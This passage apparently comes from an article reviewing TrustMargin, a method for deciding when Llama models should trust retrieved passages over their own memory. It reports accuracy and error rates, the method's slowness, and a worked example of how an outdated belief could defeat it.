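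| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 35.5 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 50.2 |

TrustMargin beat both fixed rules at every size and closed 25–41% of the gap between the better rule and a perfect choice. It still chose the retrieval answer in 34–40% of cases where the memory answer was better, and the memory answer in 22–33% of cases where the retrieval answer was better. Xu and colleagues attribute many of the mistaken choices of retrieval to passages that mention plausible names on the right topic.

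TrustMargin also needs two different answers to choose from, at least one of them good. It barely improved FLARE, which searches only when the model is unsure, because FLARE's answers were close to those from memory. TrustMargin is also slow. With it, the largest model took 4.6 seconds per question, compared with 1.0 for ordinary retrieval and 0.2 for memory alone.

A strong outdated belief could also make it fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without evidence gives "Andy Burnham" an average log-probability 4 lower than "Keir Starmer". The evidence margin would then have to exceed 5, so the question must raise Burnham's probability per token about 150 times as much as Starmer's. Articles about Burnham's appointment might not achieve this, because they could make his name likely before the model sees the question. Neither TrustMargin nor CASE directly uses a page's publication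 date or publisher, which a person would check first.
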